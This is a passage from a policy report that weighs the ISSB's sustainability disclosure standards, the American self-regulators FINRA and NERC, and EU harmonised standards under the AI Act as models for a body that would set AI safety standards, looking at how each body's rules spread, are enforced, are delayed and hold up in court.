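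The number of adopters depends on what counts as adoption. Gadinis and Fregoni count 36 jurisdictions by mid-2025, but the same figure from the IFRS Foundation (2025) includes jurisdictions that were still finalising their rules. XBRL International's *Global adoption map shows ISSB Standards gaining ground* (2025) reports that the Foundation had completed profiles of 17 of them. Of these, 14 aimed to adopt the standards in full, two to adopt only the climate disclosures and one to adopt a selection of the requirements.

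S&P Global's *August 2026* (2026) reports that 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards by 22 July 2026 and another 11 planned to. Three months earlier, the figures were 28 and 12, according to S&P Global's *May 2026* (2026). The IFRS Foundation's own total in July was more than 45. S&P Global counts voluntary as well as mandatory adoption, so the standards bind companies in fewer than 35 jurisdictions.

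### Why the standards spread

Gadinis and Fregoni ask why a private board with no legal powers did better than the EU at setting the world's rules on climate reporting. In 2022 many observers expected the EU to set those rules, because its new directive covered foreign companies with large European sales.

Part of their answer is that companies already knew the content. By 2021 more than half the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide, referred to SASB in their reports. A government that adopted the ISSB's standards was mostly making existing practice compulsory. The standards' narrow objective also helped, because securities regulators and auditors already worked with the idea of information that matters to investors. The EU's broader approach, by contrast, required companies to build new systems and analyse their whole value chains.

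Their third explanation is political neutrality. The standards belonged to neither the EU nor the United States, and governments became involved only after the text was finished. Gadinis and Fregoni argue that a country could therefore adopt the standards without appearing to give in to a foreign power. The ISSB also inherited the reputation of the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards were already used in over 140 jurisdictions.

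This is a plausible history of one success, but it can't show how much each factor mattered. GRI was also private, had no government behind it and had existed since 1997, so neutrality and familiarity were probably not enough on their own. The investor objective and the link to accounting regulators set the ISSB apart from GRI. The ISSB was also lucky, as Gadinis and Fregoni acknowledge, because both of its main rivals retreated. The American SEC adopted a climate rule in March 2024, stopped defending it in court a year later and proposed rescinding it in May 2026. The EU cut back its own directive in the same period.

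A jurisdiction can also be counted as an adopter even if it makes the standards voluntary, leaves out most of S1 or sets a start date years away. Brazil was among the first to announce adoption, and its companies were to start mandatory reporting for 2026, with the first reports in 2027. In June 2026 its securities regulator replaced the requirement with a "comply or explain" rule, which lets a company ignore the standards if it gives its reasons. The regulator wanted companies to be free to weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs.

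### What the narrow objective leaves out

Gadinis and Fregoni write that the ISSB cannot enforce its standards, so the quality of reports depends on national authorities, whose efforts will vary as they did with accounting standards. They add that partial adoption makes reports hard for investors to compare, because companies follow different parts of the same text.

The neutrality of the ISSB's standards is also open to dispute. Institutional investors, large companies and professional firms dominated its consultations, while poorer countries, civil society groups and labour organisations participated less. Some scholars conclude that the standards reflect choices about whose interests count.

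The most serious objection for AI concerns harm to others. Suppose a company's factory legally discharges a chemical that makes people downstream ill. Under the ISSB's standards, the company must report this only if lawsuits, stricter regulation or other consequences could affect its own prospects enough to matter to investors. Under the EU's "double materiality" rules, the company must also report significant effects on people and the environment, even if they will never cost it anything.

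AI safety standards deal mainly with harm of this kind. If a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, most of the people at risk own no shares in its developer. A test of what matters to investors would cover that danger only as far as the developer might have to pay for it. An AI standards body could copy the ISSB's procedures, but it would have to agree on a broader objective, which the ISSB avoided doing.

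### Largest companies first

A jurisdiction that adopts the standards also decides which companies they bind and when. Singapore, Australia and South Korea all start with large companies but measure size differently. Allens' *Mandatory climate-related financial reporting legislation* (2024) notes that Australia includes unlisted companies, whereas Japan has concentrated on listed ones. The table gives the dates for climate disclosures, except Singapore's emissions figures, which follow a separate schedule. One Stop ESG lists the three Australian thresholds for each group, and a company falls into a group if it meets two of them.

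| Jurisdiction | Companies | Financial years from |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The 30 in the Straits Times Index | 2025 |
| Singapore | Other listed companies worth S$1 billion or more | 2028 |
| Singapore | Listed companies worth less than S$1 billion | 2030 |
| Singapore | Unlisted, with revenue of S$1 billion and assets of S$500 million | 2030 |
| Australia, Group 1 | Revenue A$500 million, assets A$1 billion, 500 employees | 1 January 2025 |
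| Australia, Group 2 | Revenue A$200 million, assets A$500 million, 250 employees | 1 July 2026 |
| Australia, Group 3 | Revenue A$50 million, assets A$25 million, 100 employees | 1 July 2027 |
| South Korea | Listed on the main index, with assets of 10 trillion won | 2028 |

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Singapore addressed this by sorting existing companies by their position on 30 June 2025, so a company that later shrinks or drops out of the index keeps its original date. Australia added a test that does not depend on size. A company that files annual financial reports is also covered if it has duties under the national emissions-reporting law, according to *Who must prepare a sustainability report?*, guidance from the securities regulator ASIC. This brings in some heavy emitters that the size tests would miss.

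Singapore originally required all listed companies, whatever their size, to make the full set of climate disclosures for financial year 2025, apart from Scope 3, which would follow a year later. On 25 August 2025, almost eight months into the first year, the regulators postponed most of these requirements for listed companies outside the Straits Times Index. Eco-Business' *Singapore's climate reporting delay is 'fuel for the sustainability deprioritisation fire'* puts the number affected at over 550 companies, more than 90% of those on the exchange. The Singapore Business Federation had asked for a delay of up to two years for small and mid-sized companies, as The Edge Singapore (2025) reports, but the regulators gave companies worth less than S$1 billion five years.

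The deferred disclosures are the ones that require judgement: how a company governs and manages climate risk, how its strategy would cope with that risk, and its related metrics and targets. Scope 3 reporting became voluntary for these companies until further notice. SGX RegCo's *Extended Timelines for Most Climate Reporting Requirements to Support Companies* (2025) also delayed external assurance of Scope 1 and 2 figures from 2027 to 2029, including for the largest companies.

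The company regulator ACRA (2025) and the exchange's regulatory arm cited the uncertain world economy and companies' uneven resources. Smaller companies would have time to build data collection systems and could learn from larger companies' reports.

Every listed company must still report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2025. The head of the exchange's regulatory arm called this information "more circumscribed" than the rest. SGX's *Climate Reporting Review 2025* (2026), which the exchange's regulators wrote with researchers at the National University of Singapore, examined reports that 499 listed companies had issued by July 2025 and found that 87% already disclosed Scope 1 emissions and 93% Scope 2. The regulators therefore kept the requirement that cost companies least and postponed those that would have changed their reporting more.

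### The EU's retreat

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, was the most ambitious of these regimes. It was meant to cover about 50,000 companies, including unlisted ones, some smaller listed ones and foreign companies with more than €150 million of annual revenue in the EU. Its reporting standards contained nearly 1,100 data points on subjects from emissions to the treatment of workers. EFRAG, which advises the Commission on these standards and on accounting, estimated that a large listed company would pay €395,000 to set up its reporting and €680,000 a year after that.

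The directive applied to companies in stages, starting with the largest. In February 2025, before most of the later groups had to report, the Commission proposed removing about 80% of companies from the directive's scope and keeping only those with more than 1,000 employees. The EU postponed reporting for the later groups while it negotiated the cut. Amendments that greatly reduced the scope took effect on 18 March 2026, so most companies in the later groups will not have to report under the directive.

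Several governments had pressed for this. France called the obligations disproportionate, and Germany supported simplification and delay, although its sustainability advisers publicly disagreed. Spain wanted to phase in the rules for smaller companies instead. The American retreat strengthened the case for cuts, because European companies could argue that they faced costs their American competitors had avoided. Critics replied that weaker rules would damage investors' confidence and the EU's leadership in the field.

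The EU kept its broader objective, double materiality, for the largest companies, but it exempted most of the companies originally covered. On 3 July 2026 the Commission adopted revised standards designed to work more easily alongside the ISSB's.

### Whether the later dates hold

The Australian government has proposed doubling the financial thresholds for Group 3, the last group to start reporting, to A$100 million in revenue and A$50 million in assets. ASIC's *What small businesses need to know about sustainability reporting requirements* says some companies expecting to report in that group may no longer have to. The existing thresholds apply until the law changes.

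South Korea, by contrast, lowered its asset threshold in July 2026 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion for companies that must report starting in 2028, so the first stage covers more companies. The government acted after the conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and its financial regulator described managing climate and energy risk as essential to growth.

These cases are too few to show how often governments keep such promises, but they suggest that a later date in a phased timetable is a weak commitment. Companies that have not started reporting gain the most from a delay and may have spent little on compliance, so releasing them wastes less of their money than releasing companies that already report. A change of government or an economic shock during the waiting period gives them an opportunity to ask for a delay. In the EU, Singapore and Australia, the largest companies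 still have a duty to report, but the original plan for smaller ones has changed. Brazil shows that a government can also remove the duty on large companies before their first mandatory reports are due.

Imposing some of the requirements on smaller companies immediately seems safer than promising to impose all of them later. Singapore does this with its rule on Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and the regulators expect companies to learn from it before the harder requirements begin. The drawback is that smaller companies may never have to do more than the easy part. ACRA has made no commitment about unlisted companies below Singapore's threshold and will decide after reviewing how the larger ones managed.

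### Compliance among companies already covered

Companies subject to a disclosure rule do not always comply with it. Before moving to the ISSB's standards, Singapore required companies in certain industries to make all 11 of the TCFD's disclosures. It phased in this requirement by industry, starting in financial year 2023 with finance; energy; and agriculture, food and forest products. Companies in other industries could either make the disclosures or explain why they had not.

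| Companies in Singapore | Made all 11 disclosures, 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Duty since financial year 2023 | 36% | 48% |
| Duty since financial year 2024 | 31% | 40% |
| Comply or explain | Not given | 27% |

More than half the companies that were required to disclose, with no option to explain instead, left something out. They still did better than companies that had that option, and the group with an extra year's experience did better than the group that started later. But banks and energy companies might have reported more on climate even without the requirement, so it may not account for the whole difference. The review also checked whether disclosures were present, which is weak evidence that they were accurate or useful.

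The results for smaller companies are more encouraging than the five-year delay might suggest. Companies worth less than S$300 million made an average of three of the 11 disclosures in the 2023 review and eight in the 2025 review, while the average for those worth more than S$1 billion rose from eight to ten. Many small companies evidently learned quickly, though under less demanding rules than the ISSB's. Only 15% of companies outside the index worth less than S$1 billion had begun to use the ISSB's standards, compared with 63% of those in the index. Both figures include companies that said only that they had considered the standards.

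Evidence on the ISSB-based rules is only starting to appear. In *Climate And Sustainability Risks And Opportunities*, Ngiam reports that an AI-assisted analysis of 27 companies in the Straits Times Index found average compliance of 80.2%. Only three companies scored 90% or more. Ngiam offers the scores for reference only, because scoring methods differ.

Australia's securities regulator reviewed a sample of the first mandatory reports in May 2026. XBRL International's *Australia shares first view of mandatory sustainability reporting results* (2026) says that the quantity and quality of data had improved. The regulator also found six recurring problems, according to Libatique's *ASIC flags six compliance gaps in Australia's first mandatory sustainability reports* (2026). It reminded companies, for instance, that their climate targets include those imposed by law (Regulation Tomorrow, *ASIC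 issues early observations on sustainability reporting ahead of 30 June 2026*, 2026). By 6 May the regulator had received 259 reports for the year to December 2025. Of these, 225 came from unlisted companies, which a rule limited to listed companies would not have covered.

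## American self-regulatory bodies for brokers and the power grid

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does the same for the companies that run the power grid. Both are private bodies, each supervised by a federal agency. They can punish companies that break their rules, whereas the ISSB cannot punish a company that leaves something out of its report. Firms in either industry cannot lawfully opt out. Both bodies have a long record, but the courts are still deciding how much power the US Constitution lets Congress give to organisations like them.

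### How FINRA makes and enforces its rules

FINRA, the model for the AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, took its present form in 2007. Its powers come from the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers register with the SEC and police their own members. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the only one, so a firm it expels has to leave the business. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* puts its membership at 3,184 firms in 2025, and FINRA (2026) counts 639,723 individual representatives.

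FINRA's members fund it through compulsory fees, including one based on their income and another on their trading. FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion for 2026. In 2025, FINRA made a surplus of $252.8 million, mostly from investments, even after returning $150 million to members (FINRA, 2026). Because the fees are compulsory, an unhappy firm cannot withhold its money the way the IASB's early donors could.

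FINRA leaves fines out of its budget so that it has no financial reason to impose them. It can spend money from fines only on listed purposes, such as better supervisory technology and investor education. It spent $84.9 million on these purposes in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

Members from outside the industry outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. The SEC can approve or rewrite FINRA's rules, as it can those of other self-regulatory organisations. However, fee changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them.

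The case of Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker, shows how FINRA disciplines firms. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA accused Alpine in a 2019 complaint of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found against the firm, barred it permanently and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body, which upheld part of the decision and expelled the firm.

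A firm that loses this appeal can go to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. A fine or suspension is normally on hold while the SEC considers the appeal, but an expulsion is not. FINRA has no overall limit on fines, only guidelines that suggest a range for each kind of offence. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine until then.

### How well FINRA's discipline works

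FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, while its fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, according to figures from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) describes a steady fall in cases over the past decade. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be catching less misconduct, and the number of cases doesn't show which. The 2025 fines came to less than a tenth of one per cent of member firms' pre-tax profit, which Investment Executive puts at almost $115 billion that year, so the threat of losing the right to trade probably matters more to firms.

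Research on individual advisers suggests that this threat is weaker than it looks. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About a third of these were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. Many offenders therefore stay in the industry even though every employer can check their public disciplinary records. The study cannot show how much worse advisers would have behaved without FINRA.

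FINRA also missed some of the largest frauds. A committee of its board concluded in 2009 that its examiners had passed up opportunities to investigate Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud partly through a member firm. The SEC also failed to stop Stanford for years, so the case is poor evidence that a government agency would have done better on its own.

### How the grid's standards became mandatory

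Electricity companies founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. For nearly four decades its standards were voluntary, and NERC could not fine a company that ignored them, even if this caused a blackout in a neighbouring state.

On 14 August 2003, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. A software fault had disabled its control-room alarms, so its operators did not understand what was happening. The failure spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint investigation found several violations of NERC's standards, and its first recommendation was to make those standards mandatory, with penalties.

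Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC as the national standards body in July 2006. Canadian provinces make their own decisions about the same standards. In British Columbia, for example, the utilities regulator reviews each one before it becomes binding.

NERC's rule on trees went through the whole process:

| Date | Step |
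|---|---|
| February 2006 | NERC's board adopts the tree-trimming standard, FAC-003-1 |
| April 2006 | NERC submits it to FERC with about a hundred others |
| March 2007 | FERC approves it, along with 82 other standards |
| June 2007 | The standard becomes enforceable |
| June 2008 | NERC sends FERC its first penalties, including $180,000 for Baltimore Gas and Electric under this standard |

FERC could approve 83 standards at once because the industry had spent decades writing and using them. Even so, almost five years passed between the blackout and the first fines. Giving an AI standards body the same legal powers would not make this process much faster unless the body already had tested standards to submit.

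### What FERC can do without writing the text

Most members of NERC's drafting teams come from the industry. Companies and other interested parties then vote in separate groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, so that one group cannot outnumber the rest. A standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote before it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC. FERC can send a standard back or order a new one, but it cannot write the text.

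FERC's response to an attack on a substation shows how much influence it still has over NERC's standards. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. On 7 March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on physical security within 90 days, and NERC submitted one on 23 May. The standard referred to substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC approved it in November but objected to the word "widespread", because owners might use it to exclude some important sites. FERC could not delete the word itself, so it ordered NERC to do so, and NERC complied.

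The European Commission has almost the reverse power over accounting standards, since it can delete a passage but cannot order the IASB to write a better one. FERC's method is slower when the wording needs only a small change, but it prevents the kind of deletion the Commission threatened in 2008.

One of NERC's six regional bodies usually investigates possible violations and proposes a fine or settlement. NERC reviews the result and files it with FERC, and the penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after the filing. FERC can review the penalty on its own initiative or if the company appeals. It can also investigate and fine a company without waiting for NERC.

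| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Federal supervisor | SEC | FERC |
| Can the supervisor rewrite a rule? | Yes | No, but it can order a revision |
| Maximum fine | No overall limit | About $1.58 million per violation per day in the US, since January 2025 |
| Annual finances | $1.62 billion in operating revenue (2026 budget) | Budget of roughly $120 million (2025) |
| Staff | More than 4,000 | About 250 |

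NERC's figures leave out the regional bodies, which do most of the auditing and have larger budgets in total.

### Duties that depend on a facility's effect on the grid

NERC bases most duties on the effect equipment could have on the grid, not on the owner's revenue, because even a small town's utility can own a line whose failure would black out several states. Its standards generally cover equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more and exclude the local lines that deliver power to homes. The original tree-trimming standard covered lines of 200 kilovolts or more, plus any lower-voltage line that a regional body considered critical.

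The cybersecurity standards sort computer systems into three levels. Systems at the largest control centres count as high impact, and those that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more at a single power plant count as medium. Most other covered systems are low impact, and fewer requirements apply to them. One company can own systems at all three levels and must protect each according to its level.

The physical security standard also requires a study of each site. A voltage-based screen first identifies substations that might be important. The owner must then determine whether losing each one could make the grid unstable or start a chain of failures, and an outside organisation must verify the analysis. If losing a substation could do neither, the standard does not require a security plan for it.

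Such size thresholds fail when many small facilities behave the same way. During a California wildfire in August 2016, a fault on the transmission network made solar farms stop supplying about 1,200 megawatts because their electronics measured the disturbance incorrectly. Many wind and solar plants were too small for NERC's standards to cover them individually. NERC later lowered the threshold and set May 2026 as the deadline for registering plants of 20 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 20 megawatts) that connect at 60 kilovolts or above.

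The equivalent for AI would be to base a developer's duties on what its models could do, whatever its revenue. A small developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon would have the same duties as a large one. The potential harm would be hard to measure, though. Engineers can simulate the loss of a substation using well-understood physics, but no comparable model predicts how much harm an AI system would cause society. Revenue and computing power are cruder tests, but an official can check them before anything goes wrong.

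### NERC's speed and its penalties

The standard requiring wind and solar plants to stay connected during such disturbances took far longer than the physical security standard. FERC approved the wind and solar standard in July 2025, almost nine years after the wildfire. FERC had ordered NERC in October 2023 to write standards for these plants by fixed deadlines, but the industry repeatedly voted down the draft. In August 2024, for the first time, NERC's board used an emergency power to move a standard forward after a failed vote.

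The tree-trimming standard was slow to change too. NERC began revising it in 2007, but FERC did not approve the revision until March 2013, and it took effect in July 2014. NERC can write a rule in eleven weeks when FERC sets a deadline and the subject is narrow, as it did with the physical security standard. Without such pressure, companies that would have to pay for a new standard can delay it for years by voting against it.

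Large penalties are rare. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million in 2009 to settle with FERC and NERC over a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 cybersecurity violations by a utility that news reports identified as Duke Energy. The regional bodies close most cases as minor, without a fine, once the company has fixed the problem. This encourages companies to report their own mistakes, which an AI regulator would also want. But since 2020 FERC and NERC have withheld the names of companies that break cybersecurity standards, to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the penalties are adequate.

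North America has not had a cascading blackout on the scale of 2003 since the standards became mandatory. That is encouraging, but such blackouts were also rare before 2003, so their absence is weak evidence that the penalties helped.

### Why the Constitution limits private regulators

American courts allow the federal government to use private bodies as helpers but not to give them unsupervised power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which agreements between the largest producers and mine workers set wages and hours for everyone in a district. The Court objected that private businesses were regulating their competitors. A law that let the largest AI developers write binding rules for their smaller rivals would have the same defect.

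Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission had authority over the boards.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same reasoning to a private company that helps the telecoms regulator calculate contributions to a fund for affordable phone and internet services. The challengers said the regulator approved whatever the company sent it. The Court found it enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the regulator's consent, "regardless of how freely given".

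The horseracing cases test larger powers than calculating contributions: writing rules and punishing people who break them. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, nationwide responsibility for rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve each rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's policy.

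The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this was unconstitutional. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules, a power copied from the one the SEC has over FINRA. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit accepted that this amendment solved the problem with the Authority's rule-writing.

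The same decision struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority could investigate, search premises, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but the judges thought that was too late. They compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later. Many people would settle before any public official had looked at their case.

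The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it relied partly on the FTC's power to make new rules, which could require the Authority to ask permission before each enforcement action. The Fifth Circuit answered that an agency cannot use its own rules to change how a statute divides responsibilities. The Fifth Circuit's argument seems strongest on lawsuits, because the law let the Authority sue but gave the FTC no role. It is weaker on fines, which the FTC can reconsider from the beginning.

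The Supreme Court may resolve the disagreement. Parties from both cases, including the federal government, have asked it to do so, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* noted in June that a third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had not yet reconsidered its earlier decision in the Authority's favour.

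### Why FINRA has fared better

FINRA has kept nearly all its powers because the SEC can do everything FINRA does. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that the SEC can investigate brokers, issue subpoenas, enforce FINRA's rules, remove its directors for cause or end its role. Only the SEC can file civil suits to enforce the securities laws. The FTC had none of these powers over horseracing.

The D.C. Circuit found one gap in the SEC's supervision of FINRA in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024). In April 2023, FINRA had begun a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, which it accused of violating an earlier order more than 35,000 times. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, so the court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*,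 the court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because the firm would have to close, and a later SEC decision could not undo that.

The decision was preliminary and narrow. FINRA changed its rules so that fast-track expulsions wait for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and in April 2026 a district judge rejected most of Alpine's remaining arguments and dismissed the case, finding that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC control. Alpine plans another appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

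Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes another ongoing challenge, a suit in Delaware alleging that FINRA's public complaint alone can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC is involved. A separate question is whether people facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. In a 2026 case, the Sixth Circuit left FINRA's sanctions in place because the broker had raised the jury argument too late, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reads the majority's discussion as a guide for future challengers.

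NERC's design also looks fairly secure. Unlike the commission in *Adkins*, FERC cannot edit a standard, but it can reject one on policy grounds, and no standard binds American companies without its approval. FERC also sees each penalty before it takes effect and can bring its own cases. The horseracing law originally did not let the FTC reject rules on policy grounds, and it still does not let the FTC bring its own enforcement cases.

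### A design that courts would probably accept

Congress could let a private body write the biological-weapons test M if a federal agency could reject M for being a bad test, not only for conflicting with the law. The agency should also be able to change M or order the body to revise it. People with a financial interest in particular developers should not control the body. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the horseracing Authority let competitors regulate one another, partly because the law barred people with comparable financial interests from its board.

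If Congress creates a corporation for public purposes and gives the government permanent power to appoint most of its directors, courts may treat the corporation as part of the government. Directors with significant powers would then have to be appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. It is safer for the agency to control what a self-regulatory body does than to choose most of its directors.

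The private body could test models and propose penalties, but the agency would need its own powers to investigate, sue and overrule. An order to withdraw a model, or to bar a developer from releasing models, might do damage that a later review could not repair, so under the reasoning in *Alpine* it should not take effect until the agency has reviewed it. A dangerous model already in use could do harm in the meantime, so the law would have to give the agency an emergency power, and staff who understood the tests well enough to use that power within hours.

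## European harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU already relies on two private organisations to write the standards that fill in the details of its AI Act. Companies that follow these standards benefit from a presumption of conformity with the Act. So far the standards cover products such as hiring software, not frontier models. All of them were due by April 2025, but by December 2026 the Commission had approved only one, and the EU had postponed the duties they were meant to explain.

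### How EU product law uses standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. A law might require that a toy contain no dangerous amount of a chemical, and a standard would describe how a laboratory measures it. Three private organisations write these harmonised standards: CEN, CENELEC for electrical products and ETSI for telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, which hold the votes.

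The Commission starts the process with a formal request, which the standards organisations can refuse. A committee of experts drafts the standard and sends it to the national bodies for comments and a vote, a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex to each cited standard will match its clauses to the legal requirements they cover.

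The European Commission cannot rewrite a standard it dislikes. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it may check a standard against the law but not interfere with the technical content. It sends observers to the drafting committee so that problems come up before the final review. FERC cannot rewrite grid standards either, but it can order NERC to write one, while the Commission can only request one.

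Harmonised standards are voluntary, but some EU product laws let a manufacturer that has applied them assess its own product instead of paying an outside assessor. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can use this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for such systems.

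### What Articles 40 and 41 allow for frontier models

Article 40 of the Act, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends the presumption of conformity to two groups of duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A harmonised standard could cover most of what the Act requires of a frontier developer, including a biological-weapons test like M.

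The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten topics, all for high-risk systems: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. The request does not include a standard for frontier models. Their developers rely instead on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

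The EU AI Act also limits when the Commission may write its own common specifications. Under Article 41, the Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable period. A company that does not follow the common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

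For frontier models, the Commission therefore cannot use its fallback until it has requested a standard and the request has failed. A legislature that wanted a quicker fallback could let the public authority act without waiting for a private body to fail.

The missed deadlines probably meet part of the test for adopting common specifications for high-risk systems. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, because it valued the expertise and consensus behind standards. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. CEN and CENELEC therefore had little reason to fear being late. FERC, by contrast, got its substation security standard quickly by setting NERC a deadline, though the subject was much narrower.

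### The committee and its missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025, partly to match the final text of the law. The new decision set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, but slides by the committee's secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give the deadline as August 2026.

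The secretariat attributed the delay to the complexity and novelty of the standards, the time needed to reach consensus among many interests, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before. The Commission's timing probably added to the delay, since the committee began work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

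In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on some standards if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves months, but a standard could acquire legal effect with faults that experts already know about. The two organisations called the measure "exceptional and temporary". The Commission used the same words for its accounting carve-outs in 2004, and one of those was still in force two decades later.

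The table shows how far four of the main standards had got. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |

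The citation date comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The risk management entry comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry more than eight months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the logging draft went more than fifteen months after the due date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

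The committee's publication count overstates its progress. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which do not help a company show that its system complies. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so standards that arrive after that may need an extension or a new request.

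### How the delay postponed the law

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Because the standards were still not ready as August 2026 approached, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the start date to when they became available. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, companies would have had a transition period once standards or common specifications were ready, but the duties for Annex III uses would have started by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

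Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Regulation 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, sets these starting dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities raised costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. Fixed dates seem wiser than the Commission's proposal, which tied the start of the duties to the standards being ready. Companies that must follow a standard also help write it, so the proposal would have rewarded them for slow drafting, up to a final date.

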